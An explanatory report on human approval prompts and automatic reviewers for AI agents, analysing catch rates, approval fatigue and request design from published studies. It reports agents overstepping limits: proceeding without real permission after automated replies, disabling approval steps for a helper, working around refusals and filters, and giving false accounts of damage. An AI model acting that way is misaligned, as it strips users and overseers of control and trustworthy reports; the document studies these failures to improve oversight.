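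| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had checked everything alongside the reviewer model, the two together would have caught 943 commands (89.6%) instead of 937 (89.0%). The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed. That 5% is only six commands, but the ones the reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too, which would make a person less useful as a backstop.

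The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat.

### How far the 13.6% carries

Chance could have changed the result only slightly. The standard error of a proportion *p* among *n* people is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 1.06 percentage points here and gives a 95% interval of about 11.5% to 15.7%. If a travel company showed each of 100 users one deliberately bad booking and 15 refused it, the interval would be roughly 8% to 22%. That would be precise enough to show that the prompt misses most bad bookings, but not to compare two versions of the prompt.

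The interval accounts only for chance variation in which testers the vendor hired. It doesn't account for differences between testers and ordinary users, the most important being that the testers' own work was not at stake. A developer who might lose a week's code has more reason to read the prompt than a paid tester does. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, which describes a purpose-built test environment well. The testers may have given some of the 910 approvals because they reasonably guessed that nothing could break. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

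Each tester saw only one bad prompt, so the result doesn't show whether one tester in seven reads every prompt or every tester reads about one prompt in seven. A company could look for better reviewers in the first case but would have to change the prompts in the second. Planting several bad actions per person would distinguish the two cases, but participants might notice the first bad action and start looking for the rest.

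The drop from 17% to 5% has a similar weakness. It compares testers who saw the dangerous command at different points, and Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to show it. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented among those who had already answered 50. Fatigue is still the natural explanation for much of the decline, but the published figures don't rule out this selection effect.

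Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it used the study to explain why it was making automatic review the default in most Claude Code plans. Willison (2026), in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automatic review is better than asking people to confirm every few steps. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got past it, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

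Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions with automatic review. Manual approval did worse even though users' own projects were at stake. But the sessions were not a random sample, and users who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work, so the gap is weaker evidence than the results from the planted commands.

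### What an approval says about an action

With a catch rate, we can calculate how much a click on "Allow" lowers the chance that an action is bad. If one in 100 proposed actions is bad, 10,000 actions include 100 bad ones. If users approve 97% of all actions and 86.4% of the bad ones, they approve 9,700 actions, of which about 86 are bad. The share of bad actions falls from 1% of those proposed to 0.89% of those approved.

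An approval multiplies the odds that an action is bad by a factor equal to the approval rate for bad actions divided by the approval rate for good ones. When bad actions are rare, the approval rate for all actions is close to the rate for good ones and can be used instead, so the factor is 0.864 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.89. The factor would be zero for a perfect reviewer and one for someone who ignored the prompt and answered at random.

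A refusal is more informative. About 14 of the 300 refused actions in the example were bad, so a refused action is about four and a half times as likely to be bad as an average one. Still, about 95% of the refused actions were fine.

The 97% comes from Claude Code users working on their own projects, and the 86.4% comes from paid testers in a test environment. If ordinary users catch more bad actions than the testers did, their approvals are stronger evidence that an action is good than 0.89 suggests. If the testers refused 13.6% of everything they saw, good or bad, their approvals gave no evidence about whether an action was good. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the ordinary commands in the study, so the factor of 0.89 only illustrates how weak the evidence from an approval may be. Taken at face value, it would put these prompts close to nominal approval.

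### Wrongly refused actions

Someone who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100%, so the figure means little until it has a companion: the share of good actions that the same people refuse. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured both. The participants were American adults who did not work in the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping, in which 11 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for. In the group that concerns us here, 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. (Others had a model screen the actions first, or wrote standing rules of their own.)

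These 34 people refused 142 of their 238 overreach prompts, a catch rate of about 60%, and 5.9% of the necessary actions. They approved 40.3% of the overreach and 94.1% of the necessary actions, so an approval multiplied the odds that an action was overreach by about 0.43. This makes their approvals much stronger evidence that an action was necessary than a factor of 0.89 would.

The rate of wrongful refusals can mislead. It is lowest when users approve everything, and it can rise when they refuse a good action because they have changed their minds or would rather do it themselves. Yan therefore separates what the task required from what the participant preferred, since someone who has asked for a ride to the airport may still want to approve the fare.

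The catch rate depends heavily on which actions the tester plants. In Yan's study, 30 of 34 participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, while only seven approved a public post saying the user was travelling. Without the airport call, the group's catch rate would have been 68%. Most participants evidently thought the call was helpful, and it is hard to say they were wrong. A company could get a flattering result just by planting absurd actions. A fair test of a travel assistant would include both a ticket for the wrong week and a checked bag that nobody requested, with the results reported separately.

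Yan's participants caught 60% and Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%, but the studies differ in so many ways that no single cause of the gap stands out. More than a third of Yan's prompts were overreach, which gave people a reason to keep looking, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in an otherwise ordinary session. Yan's participants answered 18 prompts, while Anthropic's testers did worst after 50. Yan's participants also read plain descriptions that gave the recipient or the amount, and objecting to "$25 airport lounge pass" takes less expertise than objecting to a shell command. In most products bad actions are much rarer than one in three, so a test with that many planted ones probably overstates how well the approval step works.

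### Sensitivity

Two reviewers can have different catch rates because one is better at telling good actions from bad, or simply because one says no more often. Signal detection theory, which grew up around tasks such as watching a radar screen, separates the two. Its measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful refusal rate)

Here z(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. For Yan's 34 participants, z(0.597) is about 0.25 and z(0.059) is about −1.56, so d′ is 0.25 + 1.56 = 1.81. A person who cannot tell the two kinds of action apart has a d′ of zero, whether she refuses 5% of them or 95%.

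This would help to explain the testers' decline. Suppose they wrongly refused 5% of good commands early on and 1% after 50 prompts. Their d′ would then have stayed at about 0.7, and the catch rate would have fallen only because they had become more willing to approve commands. If they had kept refusing 5% of good commands, their d′ would have dropped from 0.7 to zero, meaning they were no longer telling good commands from bad. A stronger warning on the riskiest prompts might help in the first case, but in the second the testers may no longer be reading the warnings.

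d′ treats the two kinds of error as equally serious, although a wrongful refusal may waste a minute and a wrongful approval may leave the user with an unwanted, non-refundable ticket. Reviewers with a d′ of 1.81, which sounds respectable, still approved 96 overreach actions. The formula also assumes that good and bad actions form two bell curves of equal width in the reviewer's mind, a convenient assumption that is seldom checked. A product team would do better to publish the two underlying rates, from which readers can calculate d′.

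### Decision time and the number of prompts

Most products can record how long a user takes to answer a prompt. This can show that she didn't read the prompt, but not that she did. A user who answers a 200-word prompt in two seconds has not read it, while one who takes 20 seconds may have read it or may have been doing something else.

More time per prompt does not guarantee better decisions either. In another of Yan's groups, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight in the group that reviewed all 18 actions. They refused 54% of the overreach actions, compared with 60% in the other group. The difference is too small to conclude that fewer prompts did any harm, but the result suggests that cutting a short series of prompts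 nearly in half isn't enough to make people more discerning.

Shorter review times can be just as misleading. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface for people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. It showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the older display (0.85). A team that measured only speed and confidence would have judged the new design a success. These effects are all rough estimates because the study had only 12 participants, who judged finished answers rather than approving actions.

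An earlier study by the same researchers suggests why careful people miss things. Twelve employees of a large technology company, all familiar with agents, supervised an agent on three web tasks. One of nine pizza orders went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to collect recipes and ten of 12 calculations of the savings from an aquarium pass. In the failed pizza order, the agent logged that it had added three items to the basket. The participant read the log and believed it, but the basket held only two. An approval prompt that the agent writes has the same weakness, because a user can read all of it and still approve an action that differs from the description.

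The number of prompts per task is the easiest measure to collect, but perhaps also the easiest to misread. The count may fall because the system now asks only about the actions that matter, or because it no longer asks when it should.

### How often the agent asks when it should

Users can refuse an action only if they know about it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety report on an earlier agent, reports confirmation recall, which is how often the agent correctly asks the user before an action that calls for it. Recall was 91.0%, which OpenAI considered an underestimate because of flaws in the test. It was higher for the most serious actions, at 100% for financial transactions and permission changes and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

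The share of bad actions that an approval step stops is recall multiplied by catch rate. If an agent asks before 91% of bad actions and the user refuses 60% of those, the step stops about 55%. If the user refuses only 13.6%, it stops about 12%, and having the agent ask every time would add only about one percentage point. This calculation assumes that the agent is as likely to ask about a bad action as about a good one. That is probably too generous, since an agent that has misunderstood the request may not realise it should ask. Recall should also be reported with a measure of unnecessary questions, because an agent that asks about every click has perfect recall.

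OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports how often something went wrong, which is closer to what users care about. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. It ran them with and without a confirmation policy, meaning written instructions about when to stop and ask.

| Share of tests with a bad outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
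|---|---|---|
| All kinds, GPT-5.6 Sol (the older model) | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| All kinds, GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| Unauthorised transactions, GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy made a large difference to the older model and a small one to Astra, which caused fewer problems to begin with. It did not reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. OpenAI made these tests deliberately hard, so the rates do not reflect ordinary use. But the remaining unauthorised transactions are a reason for caution about the perfect score for payments in 2025, since a model that asks every time in one set of tests can still spend money without permission in another.

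An agent can also ask for permission and then act without waiting for the answer. OpenAI tells customers that Astra "waits for your input on consequential decisions". The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model in simulated cybersecurity challenges, and OpenAI included the findings in the system card. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead when the only replies were automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. The setting was extreme, with very difficult tasks and previous attempts that had failed, and Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation. But a test that scored only whether the agent had asked would have counted the runs in which it went ahead as successes.

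An agent can also remove later approval steps. In a simulation based on OpenAI's internal coding tasks, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks. Without asking, Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for its individual actions. The helper would then have produced no approval prompts, which someone reading a dashboard could mistake for a sign that the product was working smoothly. Such cases were rare, with OpenAI's monitor flagging 34 of 54,218 simulated tasks as this serious or worse.

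When an agent runs continuously, it is harder to tell when it should ask the user a question. OpenAI tested its always-on agents, called dots, on a series of tasks in which what the user allowed changed, often without anyone telling the agent. With five tasks between the first and the last, 8.6% of runs contained a moderate breach, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten, the share was 19.7%, an increase that tests of single tasks would miss.

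Finally, a refusal has to prevent the refused action. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that they had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, during a debugging session. After a while the agent stopped asking and kept working, and the developer thought it had found a way around the refusals. An agent may legitimately look for a safer route after a refusal, so a tester should record what the agent eventually did as well as which button the user clicked.

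### Why people approve

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission prompts. Just under half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, a third (33.6%) said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Many said they look at only one part of a request, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%).

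The interviewees gave several reasons, and not all of them amount to carelessness. One who approves actions by hand called it exhausting, and another complained that having to click "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of a faster tool. A developer with three hours to deliver something described generating the code, testing it and shipping it without reading anything. Others run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated space where it can do little damage, or keep backups so that they can reverse its mistakes. Approving a change without much thought may be the right decision when the user can restore the file in a minute.

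Familiarity with approval prompts may also make users less careful. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher because people were reporting on themselves.

Security researchers had seen this pattern long before AI agents. In their review of earlier work, Salerno and colleagues cite studies in which people paid less attention to security warnings after repeated exposure, an effect called habituation. For example, someone who keeps clicking through browser warnings about suspicious sites without coming to harm learns to treat the next warning as an obstacle. Studies of Android phones likewise found that people paid limited attention to permission requests and often did not understand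 them. More encouragingly, research also shows that the way a browser presents a warning changes how people respond to it.

Unlike most of those older warnings, a coding agent's approval prompts require the user to judge both what a command will do and whether the task needs it. A phone app requests access to items on a fixed list, such as the camera or the user's location, but an agent composes its commands as it goes. People seem to adjust their attention to the risk. In the survey, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect.

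These are volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, and many of the volunteers were recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media. Nearly half of the practitioners say they read prompts carefully, yet only about one in seven testers refused a clearly dangerous planted command. Some of the gap may arise because the two groups are different people in different circumstances. People may also overrate their own care, or read a command carefully without seeing what it would do. Of the survey respondents, 73% said they fully understood how their agents behave, whereas almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described partial understanding or none.

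Approval fatigue can explain only a small part of the bad approvals in Anthropic's study, although it usually gets most of the blame. If all 1,053 testers had refused dangerous commands at the early rate of about 17%, when testers had hardly begun to tire, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved the other 874.

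## Choosing which actions need approval and what the request should show

More prompts of the same kind would have done little to protect Anthropic's testers. Every prompt also takes some of the user's time, and perhaps some attention she will need for a later one. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, warns that sending every action to a person leads to approval without real review, while sending none leaves the agent without limits. Somebody therefore has to decide which actions need a prompt.

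### Sorting actions by their effects

A product team can list everything its agent is able to do and ask four questions about each action:

1. How much harm would it do if it were a mistake, counting health, privacy and reputation as well as money?
2. Could the user undo it, and would she find out in time?
3. Does it affect anyone else?
4. How much doubt is there that she wants it?

OpenAI has sorted actions in roughly this way since it launched its browser agent Operator in January 2025. According to its *Operator System Card* (2025), the company considered how much an action could harm the user or others and how easily someone could reverse a bad outcome. It also ran the agent without safeguards on 100 typical tasks. The agent made 13 errors, eight of which a user could have reversed within a few minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person, the wrong item in a food order,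 and a medication reminder with the wrong date. A user can correct a reminder in seconds, but may not notice the error until after missing a dose.

Effects on other people need separate attention because a user can accept a risk to her own money but not to a colleague's. When the agent is unsure what the user wants, a yes-or-no prompt is often a poor way to find out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who said "cancel my job". The agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Asking "Which of these jobs do you mean?" would have identified the right one, whereas "Delete this job?" would have helped only if the user had noticed the wrong name.

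For the conference trip, the sorting might come out like this:

| Action | What could go wrong | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Compare fares | Almost nothing | Go ahead |
| Place a free 24-hour hold on a fare | The hold lapses | Go ahead and tell her |
| Move a meeting in a shared calendar | Colleagues rearrange their day for nothing | Ask, unless she requested that exact move |
| Buy a non-refundable $310 ticket | She loses $310 | Ask |
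| Email the organiser that she will arrive late | She cannot take it back, and may not have wanted to say it | Ask, and show the full text |
| Send her passport number to an unfamiliar seller | Identity theft | Refuse |

The list of actions that need approval should describe effects, because an agent can usually produce the same effect in several ways. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 52 of them, a filter checked the wording of commands and missed what they would do. For example, blocking `rm`, the usual command for deleting a file, does not stop an agent from deleting the file with a line of Python. A shopping assistant has the same weakness if it asks before pressing "Buy now" but not before starting a free trial that turns into a paid subscription.

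AWS recommends using fixed rules to sort actions into tiers, because the text an agent reads could sway a language model's judgement of the risk. The rules can combine the type of action with signals such as an unusual time of day. But a fixed rule can't determine whether a user who asked for "nothing too expensive" would accept a $310 ticket. One compromise is to let a model move an action into a stricter tier but never a laxer one.

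### Tiers in current products

Operator had three safeguards that limited what it could do on its own. It asked for confirmation before finalising actions such as purchases and emails. On sensitive sites, such as email services, it used "watch mode", which paused the task if the user became inactive or left the page. It refused some tasks, including bank transactions and stock trades.

In OpenAI's tests, Operator asked for 92% of the confirmations it should have. OpenAI also credited confirmations with reducing the risk from Operator's mistakes by approximately 90%. If Operator asked at the same rate in both cases, a 90% reduction would require users to catch about 98% of the mistakes they saw. No study of real users described so far found a catch rate close to that, so the 90% is better read as the share of mistakes that users had a chance to stop.

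Watch mode survived into Operator's successor, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now says that this product is no longer available and directs users to ChatGPT Work. ChatGPT Work's browser runs on OpenAI's computers. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it can keep working after the user closes her laptop. This is nearly the opposite of watch mode, though the browser still pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. For agents that operate the user's own computer, OpenAI's *Computer Use* still advises her to stay present for payment, account and security steps, but does not describe this as enforced.

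ChatGPT is still supposed to ask before taking any action that could be hard to reverse or could create a financial, legal or other real-world commitment. A separate setting controls access to websites. By default, the browser asks before visiting each new site, but the user can let ChatGPT vet the addresses or, against OpenAI's advice, allow every site. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* also found that giving permission to visit a site does not remove the need to confirm consequential actions there.

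The set of forbidden actions has changed quickly. According to an earlier version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments at launch. It now signs in through a secure form, and payments are among the actions it asks the user to confirm.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four permission levels for connected apps such as email, ranging from asking before every action to allowing every action. Under the "low-risk" level, ChatGPT may ask about a riskier action or deny it without asking.

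Other companies draw the lines elsewhere:

| Product | Asks first | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | New websites (by default), bookings, payments, other binding or hard-to-reverse actions | Some actions, which OpenAI does not list |
| Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent | Entering sensitive information, granting authorisations, changing permission settings | Purchases, new accounts, permanent deletions, financial trades |
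| Work, an agent from the French company Mistral | Anything that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes in an outside system | Not specified |

The second row comes from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* and the third from Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*. A user who wants a $12 taxi would get an approval prompt from ChatGPT and a refusal from Claude in Chrome. She would also get an approval prompt from Mistral's agent if she asked it to fix a typo in a shared document.

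When a product asks for approval matters as much as which actions need it. OpenAI tells developers using its models that typing sensitive information into a form counts as transmitting it. A website can read what a visitor types before they press "Submit", so waiting until then to ask for approval may be too late.

### When a prompt is worth the interruption

Suppose an action has a probability *p* of being bad, and a bad one costs the user *L*. If the agent simply acts, her expected loss is *pL*. If it asks first and she catches a share *c* of bad actions, the expected loss falls to *p*(1 − *c*)*L*, but the interruption costs her *k*. Asking is therefore worthwhile when the loss it prevents is larger than the cost of the interruption:

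*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

In a 1999 paper on user interfaces, Eric Horvitz applied this kind of expected-utility reasoning to software assistants that had to choose between acting, asking and leaving the user alone.

For a user who values her time at $36 an hour, an eight-second interruption costs about 8 cents. Suppose the action has a 0.1% chance of causing a $500 loss. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, asking for approval saves an average of 0.001 × 0.136 × $500, or about 7 cents, which is slightly less than the interruption costs. At the 60% catch rate of Yan's participants, it saves 30 cents. The break-even catch rate is 16%.

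A company with weak prompts would save its users little by no longer asking for approval. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the user loses an expected 50 cents per action if the agent doesn't ask and about 51 cents, including the interruption, if it does. To reduce the loss further, the company has to improve the prompt or make bad actions rarer.

A prompt can also make the user refuse something she needed. If she refuses a share *f* of good actions and each such refusal costs her *W*, the condition becomes:

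*p* × *c* × *L* > *k* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *W*

Yan's participants refused 5.9% of necessary actions. If the delay from each wrongful refusal costs $1, these refusals add about 6 cents per prompt, bringing the total cost to 14 cents against a benefit of 30 cents. If a wrongful refusal costs more than about $3.70, for instance because the user loses a cheap fare, the prompt is no longer worthwhile. Because good actions are much more common than bad ones, even a low rate of wrongful refusals can outweigh the benefit of catching bad ones.

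These inputs are rough, and few companies know *p* to within a factor of ten, so the rule is more useful for clear cases than for borderline ones. At the same 0.1% and a 60% catch rate, asking about a $12 taxi saves less than a cent on average, while asking about a $5,000 transfer saves $3. Some losses, such as a missed dose of medicine, can't sensibly be given a dollar value. The rule also treats a rare, ruinous loss the same as a smaller, more likely one. A one-in-100,000 chance of losing $50,000 has the same expected cost as the $500 example, but a user could reasonably want a prompt for the first and not for the second.

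The smallest loss that justifies a prompt also depends on how often the agent takes bad actions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than its predecessor to take unauthorised or destructive actions. In the company's tests without a confirmation policy, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 6.8%. If *p* fell by the same proportion in ordinary use, the smallest loss that justifies a prompt would rise from about $133 to about $745, keeping the other figures the same and ignoring wrongful refusals. This assumes that people would still be as good at catching bad actions if they rarely saw one.

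### Attention as a limited budget

The rule so far treats each prompt separately. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats attention as a limited resource that every prompt uses. In the simulation, the reviewer judges perfectly up to a certain number of prompts, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each additional prompt, to a minimum of 20%. The test set contained 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. An automatic guard scored each action's risk and sent those that scored above a threshold to the reviewer.

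| Prompts before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the guard asks about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking users to approve every action let more dangerous actions through in all three cases. Turan says this follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The exact percentages are of little use for another product, but it is plausible that a prompt about a harmless action can do harm by leaving the user less attention for a later prompt that matters.

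The rule can include that damage in the cost of interrupting. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell by about 12 percentage points over 50 prompts. If fatigue explains the whole decline, each prompt lowered the rate by about 0.24 points. Suppose the user will soon have to approve a transfer with an expected loss of $50. One unnecessary prompt beforehand then costs her another 12 cents on average, more than the value of the eight seconds she spent answering it. An agent that plans ahead could save its questions for the transfer.

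Turan also had a language model label the 125 actions as three reviewers with different attitudes. The cautious reviewer labeled 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Real people may differ more or less than these simulated reviewers, but a single list of risky actions is unlikely to suit every user. That is a good reason to let users set some standing rules.

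### What a usable request contains

When a product asks for approval, the user needs enough information to refuse for the right reasons. Zhong and colleagues show how often coding agents fail to provide it, using 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026 that cover 13 tools. The user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 31 of those, the prompt gave too little information for anyone to judge, and in 80 the user had allowed the agent to act without prompts. These add up to 111, so six reports belong to both groups.

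Some of the 31 prompts showed a long chain of commands that few people could understand. Others were short but just as unclear. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the file contains, so the user has to guess what it will do.

Where Zhong and colleagues could determine whether the user recovered the files, the damage was irreparable in 40% of cases and took substantial effort to repair in another 29%. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. These percentages don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because people mostly report memorable disasters, but they do show how such failures happen.

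For the flight, "Buy this ticket?" could become:

> **Pay $310 to the airline for one seat to New York?**
> Tuesday 9 March, leaving Los Angeles at 8:00 a.m. and arriving at 8:10 p.m., with one stop.
> **You cannot get this money back** if you cancel.
> A nonstop flight costs $370 and takes 3 hours 40 minutes less.
> You are seeing this because the ticket is non-refundable and you did not say whether a stop is acceptable.
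> *Buy this one · Show the nonstop · Don't buy*

The example request states the effect in plain words and gives the amount, the recipient and the part that the traveller can't undo. OpenAI's earlier cloud-browser page gave users a similar checklist: the website and recipient, the item and date, any change to price or account, and the proposed action. The example also includes an alternative, so the traveller can choose another option instead of only refusing. It gives a reason for asking, which directs her to the doubtful part. If every prompt gives the same reason, she will soon stop reading it.

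When an agent asks for approval of a payment, the amount and recipient shown should come from the checkout page or the payment system, because an agent that has misread the order will also describe it wrongly. YoloFS, an experimental system by Zhong and colleagues, applies the same idea to files. It records what a command actually changed and holds the changes back until the user accepts them. It asks beforehand only about actions the user can't reverse later, such as letting the agent read a secret key. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed and undid the damage themselves, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and interrupted the user less often.

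A fuller request takes longer to read. If the new prompt takes 20 seconds instead of eight, the cost rises from 8 cents to 20. If it also raises the catch rate from 13.6% to 60%, the benefit rises from 7 cents to 30, and a net loss of 1 cent per prompt becomes a net gain of 10 cents. If the catch rate barely changes, the extra text wastes the reviewer's time. AWS advises showing the reviewer only the facts she needs to decide and keeping the full record (the agent's reasoning, its sources and the possible consequences) where she can open it.

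An approval request also needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers. AWS recommends setting a time limit, after which the system asks another reviewer or takes a safe default, usually blocking the action. A consumer rarely has a second reviewer, so an unanswered request should count as a refusal. When she is booking travel, the assistant should also tell her if the fare is about to expire.

### Automatic reviewers

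A growing number of products send most actions to a model for review instead of to the user. Anthropic made this the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that most Claude apps would follow. Automatic approval is also the default in the version of Claude in Chrome that uses the Cowork side panel.

The Claude Code reviewer, as Anthropic first described it, worked in three stages. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, went ahead without review. So did edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect later. A fast filter checked everything else and gave a one-word answer. If the filter flagged an action, a slower check reasoned about it and made the final decision. The reviewer saw the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations could not lead it to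 a bad decision.

When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions manually.

Anthropic tested this design on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees and 52 real cases of overreach. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions and missed about nine of the overreach cases (17%), so it can pick out the actions worth asking about. If 100 of every 100,000 actions were bad, it would flag about 83 of them and 400 harmless ones. A flagged action would then have about a 17% chance of being bad, up from 0.1%, and asking about it would save much more than it cost, even with an inattentive user. An action the reviewer let through would have about a 0.017% chance of being bad. With $500 at stake, a perfect human check of that action would save 8.5 cents on average and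 cost 8 cents.

Automatic review did better than people on both the planted commands and the flagged work sessions. In the sessions, the rate of serious unrequested harm was 2.4% with automatic review and 6.3% when people reviewed, and automatic review did better at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

The main objection is that Anthropic decides for many users what gets blocked. It wrote the reviewer's instructions and more than twenty default blocking rules, which users can edit but many will never open. Anthropic also chose how to balance the two kinds of error. The fast filter alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overreach, but it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. By adding the slower check, Anthropic accepted more missed overreach in exchange for far fewer needless blocks. That may well be the right choice for most people, but someone with a fragile database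 and the patience to deal with more needless blocks might have chosen differently.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic did. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, which suggests why ambiguity is hard. For example, a request to tidy up a code change does not authorise overwriting the project's history. Only the user knows what she meant, so asking her is most useful in these cases.

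An automatic reviewer also does not check most of the decision process. It would not flag fare A, because buying a ticket the traveller requested is neither dangerous nor unauthorised.

Even with automatic review, Anthropic recommends that developers review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its guide for Claude in Chrome suggests supervising closely, or switching to manual approval, for work involving money, important files or messages sent in the user's name. If automatic review is the default, the user has to recognise such work in advance and remember to switch to manual approval. It is safer to always ask the user about certain actions, whatever the result of the automatic review, as Claude in Chrome already does when a site requests sensitive information.

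### Whether supervising weakens the supervisor

Manual approval and the advice to step in for important work both depend on the user still being able to judge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) disputes that users keep this ability, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", which describes how the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is for the rare case when she has to step in.

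Approval fatigue may pass after a night's sleep, but Mitchell and colleagues worry about a slower loss of skill. A person who hands over a task has fewer chances to weigh evidence or notice that something looks odd, and a beginner may never learn to do the task. A traveller who has not searched for a flight in three years may no longer know whether $310 is a good price, even if she reads the whole prompt.

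Approvals can also create a feedback loop, because developers often use them to train or evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends it. Those summaries then make users more likely to approve the next request without checking it carefully.

The evidence is stronger for some parts of the argument than for others. It comes from decades of research on automation, newer studies of AI use, many of which concern writing or general critical thinking, and developers' accounts of their own boredom. Showing that months of approving an agent's actions make a person worse at the task would require testing the same people repeatedly, and the studies of approval described so far lasted about a session. The feedback loop is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".

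Their remedies fall into six groups. The first adds friction at chosen moments, for example by having the traveller write down the most she would pay before she sees the assistant's choice. Another saves her attention by letting the agent work within limits, grouping related changes for a single review, and having software do the checks that need no judgement. A third monitors the reviewer by planting errors or looking for signs such as review times that stay flat while the work gets more complex. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use this data for surveillance.

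The other three groups cover training, scheduling and the design of the reviewer's role. They include regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, shared shifts, and incentives that reward careful review instead of speed. One recommendation is that the reviewer should not benefit from the output she approves, a condition that someone buying her own ticket can't meet. Consumer products can use more of the first two groups, although Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike designs that make them rely less on the system.

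One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise along the way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The tools do differ in this way, but that shows only that adapting will be harder.

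Others argue that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that an explanation can be wrong, and that no interface can make up for an exhausting shift. The improved display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested hardly made people more accurate, which supports Mitchell's caution.

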